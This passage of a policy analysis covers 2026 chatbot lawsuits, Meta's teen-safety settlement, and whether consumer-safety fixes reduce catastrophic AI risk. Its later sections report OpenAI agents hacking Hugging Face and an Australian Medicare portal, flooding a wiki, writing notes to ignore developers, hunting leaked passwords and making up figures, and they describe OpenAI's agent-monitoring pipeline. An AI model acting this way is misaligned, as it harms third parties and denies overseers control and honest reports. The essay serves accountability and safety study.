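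In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology, agreed to settle with families in several states. The families avoided a long trial, but no jury decided whether the chatbot's design was defective. The terms were not public, so outsiders could not tell whether Character.AI had bound itself to keep its ban on open-ended chat for minors.

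Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) that Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October. The lawsuits may have contributed, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the company's other troubles. According to TechSpot, 42 attorneys general objected when the company proposed to sell users' chats. Character.AI said in early December that a buyer had won the platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that the accounts and data of under-18s would not be transferred. The new owner may not consider itself bound by a previous owner's announcement, but SB 243 will apply to it in California.

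### The families' cases against OpenAI

The Raine family's suit was one of several in California's courts. In February 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a court had coordinated the mental-health cases there into a single proceeding and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. California uses this procedure when cases in different courts raise the same questions. One judge manages the shared work before trial, but each plaintiff keeps a separate claim. By December the proceeding, called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, had 33 cases.

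Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that also worked on the early Character.AI suits, announced three more lawsuits in October. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. His family alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that over three months convinced him life was suffering. According to the group, he had no history of mental illness and the police found no family or emotional cause. If that is accurate, a safeguard that looks for known signs of crisis might have had little to detect until late. The other two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say months of conversation with ChatGPT caused their psychosis, from which they are recovering.

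The coordinated claims centre on the design and release of GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. OpenAI's later repairs cannot disprove the claim that the older product was defective, and they might help the plaintiffs. US courts usually do not let plaintiffs use a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, because allowing it would discourage repairs. But California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this rule does not apply to strict product liability, where the plaintiff has to prove a defect but not carelessness. The families' lawyers could therefore try to show a jury the October 2025 retraining as evidence that a safer design was possible. A company facing such claims would still have good reason to make repairs, since every further injury could bring another lawsuit.

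### The states' claim that safety statements were deceptive

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits with the same lawyers and long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, about harmful products.

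Under the FTC's test for deception, which many states follow, a state must show that a statement or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and matters to that person's choices. It does not have to prove that ChatGPT's design was defective, and it usually does not have to prove intent to deceive. OpenAI's public statements are therefore part of the evidence. The states cite its age ratings of 12+ and 13+, its description of the product as trustworthy and reliable, and safeguards that users can easily get around. They also cite the company's own admissions about agents that exceeded their authority. Iowa has a separate count on how OpenAI tested autonomous agents.

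The states' complaints also cite sycophancy, along with the chatbot's imitation of human emotion, as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged and dependent. OpenAI has described the April 2025 update as a mistake in training and review. The distinction matters in court because a company that corrected a mistake looks very different from one that profited from it. The New York Times reported that OpenAI had internal goals for daily use, which could help the states' case.

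Another count accuses OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent or adequate age checks. A proposed federal class action filed on 13 October makes a related claim on behalf of a mother and her two children.

The deception claim could discourage companies from making safety promises at all. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the statements the states attack include OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, which the states could not have cited if OpenAI had never made it. Lawyers could also reasonably advise companies to word their statements vaguely. A state can compare "we alert parents when a teenager is in acute distress" with the company's record, but courts tend to excuse vague praise such as "we care deeply about families," which tells parents less.

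A company that stays silent is not completely safe, since leaving out an important risk can also be deceptive. Admitting weaknesses offers some protection too. OpenAI called its parental controls "not foolproof" at launch and has published test scores that fell, and both disclosures will help it argue that it did not mislead anyone on those points.

Lawmakers can reduce the problem by making disclosure compulsory, so that a company cannot escape scrutiny by promising nothing. SB 243 requires disclosure of suicide protocols. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires it for catastrophic risk. Large developers must publish a safety framework and may not make materially false statements about whether they follow it.

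### OpenAI's defence and the rulings so far

OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgment, arguing in its February statement that these were complex cases and that first filings often leave out important circumstances. That is a fair general point. In the Raine case, the company also blamed misuse of ChatGPT and cited the chatbot's repeated referrals to help.

A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The argument has a solid basis, because US law does not generally oblige a company to protect strangers from a customer's crimes.

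OpenAI may find it harder to claim ignorance as its monitoring improves. The company now has software that scans for danger to others and staff who review some flagged conversations. Each flag is a record of what the company could have known. A developer that never monitored conversations would have a better claim to ignorance, which is an awkward result if the law is meant to encourage monitoring. Legislators could require a reasonable level of monitoring and protect companies that meet it.

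In the best-known ruling so far in the state cases, a federal judge returned Florida's suit against OpenAI to state court in September 2026 (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The judge did not decide whether OpenAI had deceived anyone, but the ruling affects how the company must defend itself. Federal courts can bring similar cases together before one judge, whereas OpenAI now faces many of the same claims in nine states' courts. Those courts could disagree about whether the same sentence on its website was misleading, and OpenAI may end up following the strictest ruling in what it writes for everyone.

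### Meta's settlement

Suits of this kind can lead to settlements, as the states' case against Meta did. The states accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use by children and of misleading the public about the risks. According to the California Attorney General, the trial began in federal court on 18 August 2026. The two sides announced a settlement eight days later.

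Meta (2026) put the payment at about $18 billion over ten years. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains that the $17.1 billion figure some officials gave covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, but not Texas, which settled separately for more than $1 billion. Meta will pay about $5.3 billion of its total only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and each pay a matching sum.

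The protections matter more here than the money. Teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day across both apps, which only a parent can lift, and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. Most terms last ten years, but the daily limit and overnight block initially last five. The settlement is a consent judgment, an agreement that becomes a court order once a judge approves it. If Meta later dropped a protection, the states could ask the court to enforce the order without proving their original case. An independent auditor will test compliance every year for five years. After that, the states may have to find violations themselves.

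Meta's published list of protections does not mention chatbots, AI characters or the Meta AI assistant. It covers feeds, notifications, filters, contact with strangers and time spent on Instagram and Facebook. If the list is complete, the company's pause on teenagers' use of AI characters and its alerts about distress remain voluntary. But the list only summarizes the judgment, which is the document that binds the company, and the full text may cover more.

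Two of the terms could still strengthen those measures indirectly. Meta must improve the software that identifies 13- to 17-year-olds who give an adult birthday, and the pause on AI characters relies on that kind of age detection. Meta must also encourage parents to set up supervision, and parents can receive alerts about conversations with the assistant only if they have done so.

EPIC, a privacy organisation, welcomed the settlement but said that more was needed to deal with abusive data practices. New Mexico and Florida are not on Meta's list of participating states. New Mexico had won a judgment of nearly $1 billion against the company earlier that month. Its attorney general objected that the national deal lacked child protections his state had already secured at trial, according to Gioino (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*. States that settle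 get limits sooner and avoid the risk of losing, but they get only limits the company will agree to.

The judgment also leaves open personal-injury and school-district claims against Meta, along with state investigations named in a letter from Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. The letter is not attached to the judgment, so it is unclear whether any of those investigations concerns chatbots. On the day of the settlement, Weiser said that AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*). The eight states sued OpenAI seven weeks after the settlement.

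## Whether fixes after consumer scandals reduce catastrophic risk

Most lawsuits over chatbots concern harm to individuals. The companies being sued also build models that could contribute to mass harm, and the fixes they made after the scandals of 2025 could either reduce that risk or increase it.

On one view, a company that fixes a flattering or offensive chatbot gains habits and tools that also guard against catastrophe. This is true only if the scandal leads the company to build something it lacked, such as a new test, and the company keeps using it after the press loses interest. The measure must also suit a catastrophic threat, and the company must apply it to that threat in time.

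The opposite view, the diversion claim, is that such fixes leave people less protected against catastrophe. Work on visible harms may use up limited staff, computing power and managers' attention. Improved figures on those harms may also falsely reassure managers or regulators about other risks. Both claims can be true at once, since a company could take engineers from its cyber team to build a tool that helps against cyberattacks.

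### Stopping a launch and testing behaviour

OpenAI had a procedure for stopping dangerous models before it had one for flattering models. OpenAI explained at the time that, under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group uses two reports to advise on whether to deploy a model, one on what the model can do and one on how well its safeguards work.

After the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted that its review of general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of catastrophic risks. It promised to treat behaviour problems as launch-blocking "like we do other safety risks". The company was therefore applying a practice from its catastrophic-risk work to its consumer work, whereas the carry-over claim is that consumer fixes improve the handling of catastrophic risks.

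The flattery episode made OpenAI more willing, at least on paper, to act on bad impressions of a model even when its test scores are favourable. This could matter for catastrophic risk, because nobody has a test for a danger that nobody has foreseen. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the closest later case. Staff trying out a model built for long tasks saw failures that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. It credited this to "iterative deployment", meaning release in small steps, and not to anything it learned from GPT-4o. Two months later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor test scores, so that decision did not depend on the new willingness either.

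Tests of behaviour are more likely to carry over to catastrophic risk, because flattery and breaking out of a test environment are both tendencies, which tests of capability can miss. The most direct evidence comes from an OpenAI experiment, described in posts that the third-party site Sulat reproduces. OpenAI trained a model to behave well only in health conversations, and the model also did better on unrelated tests of deception and reward hacking (earning a high score in training without doing the intended task). If that result holds up, retraining a chatbot to treat distressed users well could make it more honest elsewhere.

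OpenAI called the work an early step, and GPT-5.6 Sol is a reason for caution. By July 2026, the model's scores on OpenAI's mental-health test had fully recovered. That month, it was among the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their maximum hacking ability, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber intelligence agency. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, so the conditions were unusual. Even so, the model's good replies to people in crisis did not guarantee that it would behave well when it had tools and a difficult task.

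### Tools for noticing danger

ChatGPT's safety summaries, notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, are the consumer fix that could most obviously help against catastrophic misuse too. Someone planning an attack could spread questions over several chats so that each looks like schoolwork, and the summaries might help connect them. OpenAI has said only that it "may explore" using them for biology and cyber safety.

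Using notes to connect a user's conversations would probably work less well against people planning attacks. A person in distress has little reason to hide it and usually keeps the same account, but an attacker can open a new account for each question, so there would be no earlier notes to connect. False alarms would also be a bigger problem. Suppose, as an invented example, that 120 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users are planning an attack, and a detector wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000. It would flag about 120,000 innocent people, or 1,000 for every real plotter. Each false alarm could also do more harm, because a biologist wrongly flagged for terrorism could lose their account, while someone wrongly flagged for suicide risk is shown a helpline number they don't need.

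A less well-known tool searches past conversations for points where the user's mood worsens. AI models then judge whether ChatGPT's behavior was the cause. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely as others to contain breaches of the Model Spec. The company uses the signal only to decide where to look for problems and does not train the model to score better on it. This is an advance on April 2025, when OpenAI rewarded the model directly for users' approval. But the tool only detects problems that upset the user. Someone who gets help with a weapon will be pleased, and when an agent attacks another company's server, the victim is not in the conversation.

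OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents is structured similarly to its parental alerts, although the company has not linked the two. In the system it described in August 2026, detectors read a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Parental alerts have the opposite default, since a parent is notified only if a reviewer sees acute distress. A company can more easily justify a cautious default when a false alarm loses it half an hour of computing than when it frightens a family.

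Many of the other fixes have no obvious use in preventing a catastrophe. Parental controls, the removal of AI characters and reminders to take a break protect vulnerable users from a product, but safeguards against biological weapons have to stop a capable adult from using the product to harm other people. Identity checks are a partial exception, because a company could require them before giving detailed help in a dangerous field.

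### Learning from rocket failures

The claim that fixes after consumer scandals reduce catastrophic risk assumes that companies learn from public failures and remember what they learned. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010), a study of organisations that launch satellites and other payloads into orbit, offers some support for this assumption. It found that these organisations learned more effectively from failures than from successes, and that knowledge gained from failure faded more slowly. How much they learned also depended on the size of the failure and their earlier experience.

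NASA's response to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 shows how thoroughly an organization can study a failure. Within months, a special commission had gone through 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. OpenAI's account of the flattering update was unusually detailed for a technology company, but OpenAI wrote it alone and chose what to include. The New York Times later reported, for instance, that before launch staff had set up a channel to discuss the model's sycophancy, which the account did not mention.

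The comparison with rockets fails in several ways. A rocket either reaches orbit or does not, and its owner bears much of the loss, whereas people can argue for months about whether a chatbot harmed someone, and the user bears the harm. Rocket makers also applied what they learned from failed launches to later launches. The carry-over claim assumes that a lesson about flattery will prevent something very different, such as a cyberattack. Madsen and Desai did not test that kind of transfer. Companies also don't always retain the lessons of a failure. For example, xAI stopped updating its public prompts about six months after the failure that had led it to publish them.

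Companies may also fail to learn from one another's failures. The Space Review reports that SpaceX lost its third Falcon 1 rocket when leftover thrust pushed the first stage into the second just after they separated. Atlas and Thor missiles had failed for the same reason about 40 years earlier. In a similar case in AI, xAI opened its image tool to everyone on X seven months after OpenAI's public promise about launch-blocking behaviour.

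### Limited staff

The claim that consumer scandals divert staff from catastrophic risks is plausible when a safety team is very small. The Washington Post reported that two or three people were responsible for preventing major harms on Grok, so any time they spent on offensive posts left less for other dangers. But they might not have spent that time on biological weapons otherwise, and xAI might have employed fewer people if no scandal had occurred.

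At OpenAI, Johannes Heidecke worked on both catastrophic risk and harm to consumers. The Decoder quoted him as the company's chief of preparedness when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and six months later he was explaining its work on users in mental-health crises. Consumer problems could have taken some of his limited attention away from catastrophic risk, but he was also well placed to apply lessons from one field to the other.

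Other work needed different people. The psychiatrists who rated ChatGPT's replies would not otherwise have been securing OpenAI's research computers. Computing power is easier to move than expertise. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring of agents adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing being monitored, and monitoring that expensive has to compete with other uses of computing power, including consumer safety.

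The clearest public dispute over staffing came in August 2026. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Even if the newspaper was right, its report does not show that the staff moved to consumer safety, as the diversion claim requires. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to publish how many people worked on each kind of risk before and after its scandals. Neither OpenAI nor its rivals appear to have published these figures.

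### False comfort and the Texas City refinery

A well-known warning about false comfort comes from the oil industry. On 23 March 2005 an accident at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety, which concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents that mostly hurt one worker at a time, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions that can kill many. BP had made real progress on personal safety, but the panel concluded that the company had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that its major hazards were under control, and that relying on those rates had created "a false sense of confidence".

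An AI developer's compliance rate for conversations about self-harm covers one user at a time, just as an injury rate covers one worker at a time. Managers who see the compliance rate rise could conclude that their models are becoming safer in general, while the chance of a large-scale cyberattack grows without being measured.

The panel also described something like the diversion claim. BP's head office had ordered so many well-meant programmes that refinery staff were overloaded, and this "initiative overload" may have weakened process safety. An AI company that answers every scandal with a new programme runs a similar risk. But the panel could not establish whether BP had ever deliberately held back money for safety, and it was instructed not to look for the causes of the explosion. Its findings therefore don't prove that attention to slips and falls caused the disaster.

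The comparison with BP calls for caution for three more reasons. First, refinery engineers knew how to measure process safety, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, called on BP to use new indicators and improve its incident reporting. AI developers have no agreed indicators to adopt. Second, a fall from a ladder and an explosion have separate causes, but one training method can produce both flattery and dangerous persistence, so consumer failures may reveal more about catastrophic risk than injuries did at BP. Third, OpenAI has kept separate measures for the two kinds of risk since before its scandals.

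No public decision or statement appears to have relied on consumer scores as proof of wider control, which would be a sign of false comfort. OpenAI has said nearly the opposite. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company warned in September 2026 that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer." Outsiders are more likely to be falsely reassured. A parent or legislator who reads that bad replies have fallen by 65% may not know that the figure covers only a few kinds of conversation.

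### Learning when disasters are rare

Consumer failures are common enough that OpenAI can see within days whether a fix has helped. If a model fails in 9.9% of test replies about self-harm, 1,000 replies will contain about 99 failures. AI catastrophes provide no such feedback. Even 24 months without one is statistically compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any risk up to about 12% a month. The Baker panel similarly warned that time without an accident may breed complacency.

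In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz suggested that organisations with little experience of disaster study each event in more detail and from more points of view. Organisations can also learn from events that nearly happened and from imagined ones, as airlines learn from near-collisions and armies from war games. Morgan reported in *Learning From Failed Attempts* that Madsen drew a similar lesson from his rocket research and recommended learning from smaller, cheaper mistakes.

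March and his colleagues noted that near-misses support two opposite conclusions. A near-collision shows both that planes can come dangerously close and that the crew managed to avoid the crash. People disagreed in the same way about OpenAI's agents in 2026. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that some technologists, including Anthropic's chief executive, feared the Hugging Face breach was only the beginning, while many security experts thought basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents.

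This method also suits aviation better than AI. A near-collision has almost the same causes as a collision, but nobody knows whether an agent that hacks a website to finish its task is close to causing something far worse. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a lesson about one may not apply to the next. With biological weapons, there may be no near-misses to study, because a user who receives dangerous help has no reason to report it.

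The agent failures still weaken one argument for the diversion claim. By 2026 OpenAI could learn from small failures that were much closer to the dangers it feared, so it no longer needed to draw its lessons from a chatbot that flattered people. Without such failures, a company could learn about catastrophic risks only from consumer scandals or not at all.

### Whether the safety frameworks changed

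The dates of changes to companies' frontier safety frameworks, and the stated reasons for them, mostly suggest causes other than the scandals. If the scandals had led companies to take catastrophic risk more seriously, the frameworks should have changed soon afterwards, in ways that reflected what had gone wrong.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework came out before the flattering update, so the update cannot have influenced it. The company kept the framework through the rest of 2025, including after the Raine lawsuit. In May 2026 it added the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices matched "emerging legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026). CIO Dive reported that the new framework was a response to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

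OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is broader than its older Preparedness Framework in some respects. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the new framework treats a risk as systemic if a single incident could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage, thresholds far below those in the Preparedness Framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. The EU code also lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, so the law made OpenAI again address a subject close to persuasion, after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework.

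Even the lower threshold would not cover most of the harm in the scandals. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in separate conversations over a year, no single incident would exceed the threshold of 50.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. It cited the Hugging Face breach and Astra's hacking ability, not flattery, teenagers or mental health. By 28 September it was arguing that developers should produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement-learning run. This documentation would be modelled on the safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk common in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presents this as an aim, with a framework to codify it still in preparation.

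xAI's timing looks more suggestive. It published its Risk Management Framework on 20 August 2025, six weeks after Grok praised Hitler. But xAI had promised such a policy at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, released a draft in February 2025 and missed its own deadline for the final version in May. The scandal may have hurried the company along, though it did not start the work.

xAI's limits don't reflect the scandal either. To guard against weapons, xAI allowed a model to answer at most one in 20 restricted questions. To guard against loss of control, it required a model to lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it appears to believe. MASK usefully measures behaviour and not only capability, but a model could pass while lying 49% of the time. Neither limit would have stopped the antisemitic posts, which didn't involve weapons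 or require the model to contradict its beliefs.

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, six months before Reuters revealed that the company's rules let chatbots flirt with children. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In April 2026, Meta released an updated version with Muse Spark, a more capable model, and tested that model for loss of control as well. These risks have little to do with how chatbots talk to children.

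The independent experts who grade AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index saw little change after the scandals. The index covers areas including current harms, safety frameworks and preparation for existential risk.

| Edition of the index | OpenAI | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | D+ | D− | F |
| July 2025 | C | D | D |
| December 2025 | C+ | D | D |

All three companies improved more between the first two editions than between the last two. Meta's scandal and its first protections for teenagers both came between July and December 2025, and its grade stayed the same. xAI's grade also stayed the same, although the company had published its framework in the meantime. The grades are a rough guide because the institute changed its questions between editions, and a scandal can lower a company's mark for current harms while its work on preventing catastrophe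 improves.

New laws explain the changes at OpenAI better than the scandals do, and the scandals did not create those laws. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. California's SB 53 came out of a long debate over catastrophic risk and followed Governor Newsom's veto of a stricter bill in September 2024. The consumer scandals helped produce a different law, SB 243.

Companies may not learn the most from legal pressure. *Failure is an option* (2024), a review of research on failure, includes product recalls among the subjects studied. In one such study, Pamela Haunschild and Mooweon Rhee (2004) found that carmakers learned more from voluntary recalls than from those a regulator ordered. A company might likewise write a framework that satisfies a statute without changing how its engineers work. But the voluntary frameworks of 2025 left a great deal out, and a company cannot withdraw a legal duty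 when it becomes inconvenient.

### The agent incidents and the promise to communicate early

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to communicate proactively about updates to ChatGPT's models. The promise did not cover accidents with experimental agents, so OpenAI could stay silent about such accidents without breaking it. But if the flattery episode had taught OpenAI to speak up early in general, its conduct in the summer of 2026 should reflect that.

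In one case, OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a German website for software developers, and left roughly 17,000 posts on it. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported that unnamed employees had told Reuters they had known about it for weeks.

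OpenAI's models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, but the company could not have disclosed it early because it did not know about it. Accounts differ on how long OpenAI took to find out. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites sources who said OpenAI failed to notice for a week, until well after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI. Wheatley wrote that Hugging Face informed OpenAI several weeks after the event. In both accounts, outsiders dealt with the attack before OpenAI did.

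The breach of an Australian government website is the best test, because documents tabled in parliament give exact dates. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then hacked into the Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records. The timeline comes mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

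| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 24 July | Australia's cyber agency publishes a notice about the Hugging Face breach, unaware of the one in Canberra | 35 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the Medicare breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
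| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

The 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach reflect poor monitoring more than secrecy, since staff found it only in a review of billions of past agent runs. The next 29 days are harder to excuse because OpenAI knew that its agent had broken into a government system, and others could still find the flaw it had used. OpenAI then wrote to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. The Australian government was responsible for the last nine days.

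Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long". Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems may have been affected and that Albanese had told Altman he was disappointed.

OpenAI published rules for reporting such incidents on 16 September, 11 days after it admitted its silence about the wiki. Any employee can now flag a case and, if colleagues overrule them, appeal to senior leadership. The company aims to disclose simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. It released six reports on the same day. In one, a model had written notes telling its future self to ignore developers' messages. In another, a model looking for earnings data searched for leaked passwords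 to online services and, when it still could not get the data, made up the figures.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six cases as behaviour OpenAI had observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin dated the earliest to October 2025. Both can be true if OpenAI noticed that case long after it happened, as it did with the Medicare breach. The Medicare breach was not among the six, although OpenAI had already written to Services Australia.

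The 12-day limit would not have applied to this breach, because OpenAI puts complex cases that involve other organisations on a slower track without a fixed deadline. If the limit had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 28 August, 13 days before it sent its email. OpenAI has a good reason to delay publication in complex cases, since details of an unrepaired flaw could help attackers, but this does not justify a delay in telling the victim privately. The published targets cover only public reports, so they set no deadline for privately warning victims, who most need to know promptly.

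This is poor evidence that fixes made after consumer scandals carry over to catastrophic risk. Sixteen months after OpenAI promised to communicate more proactively about ChatGPT, it had no comparable rule for its agents. It wrote one only after outside researchers and a news agency exposed its silence. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no disclosure standards, and that he hoped its example would inform regulation.

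By October, OpenAI was citing the incidents in its requests to governments. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. Australia's government, which had set up a taskforce after the Medicare breach, planned to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.
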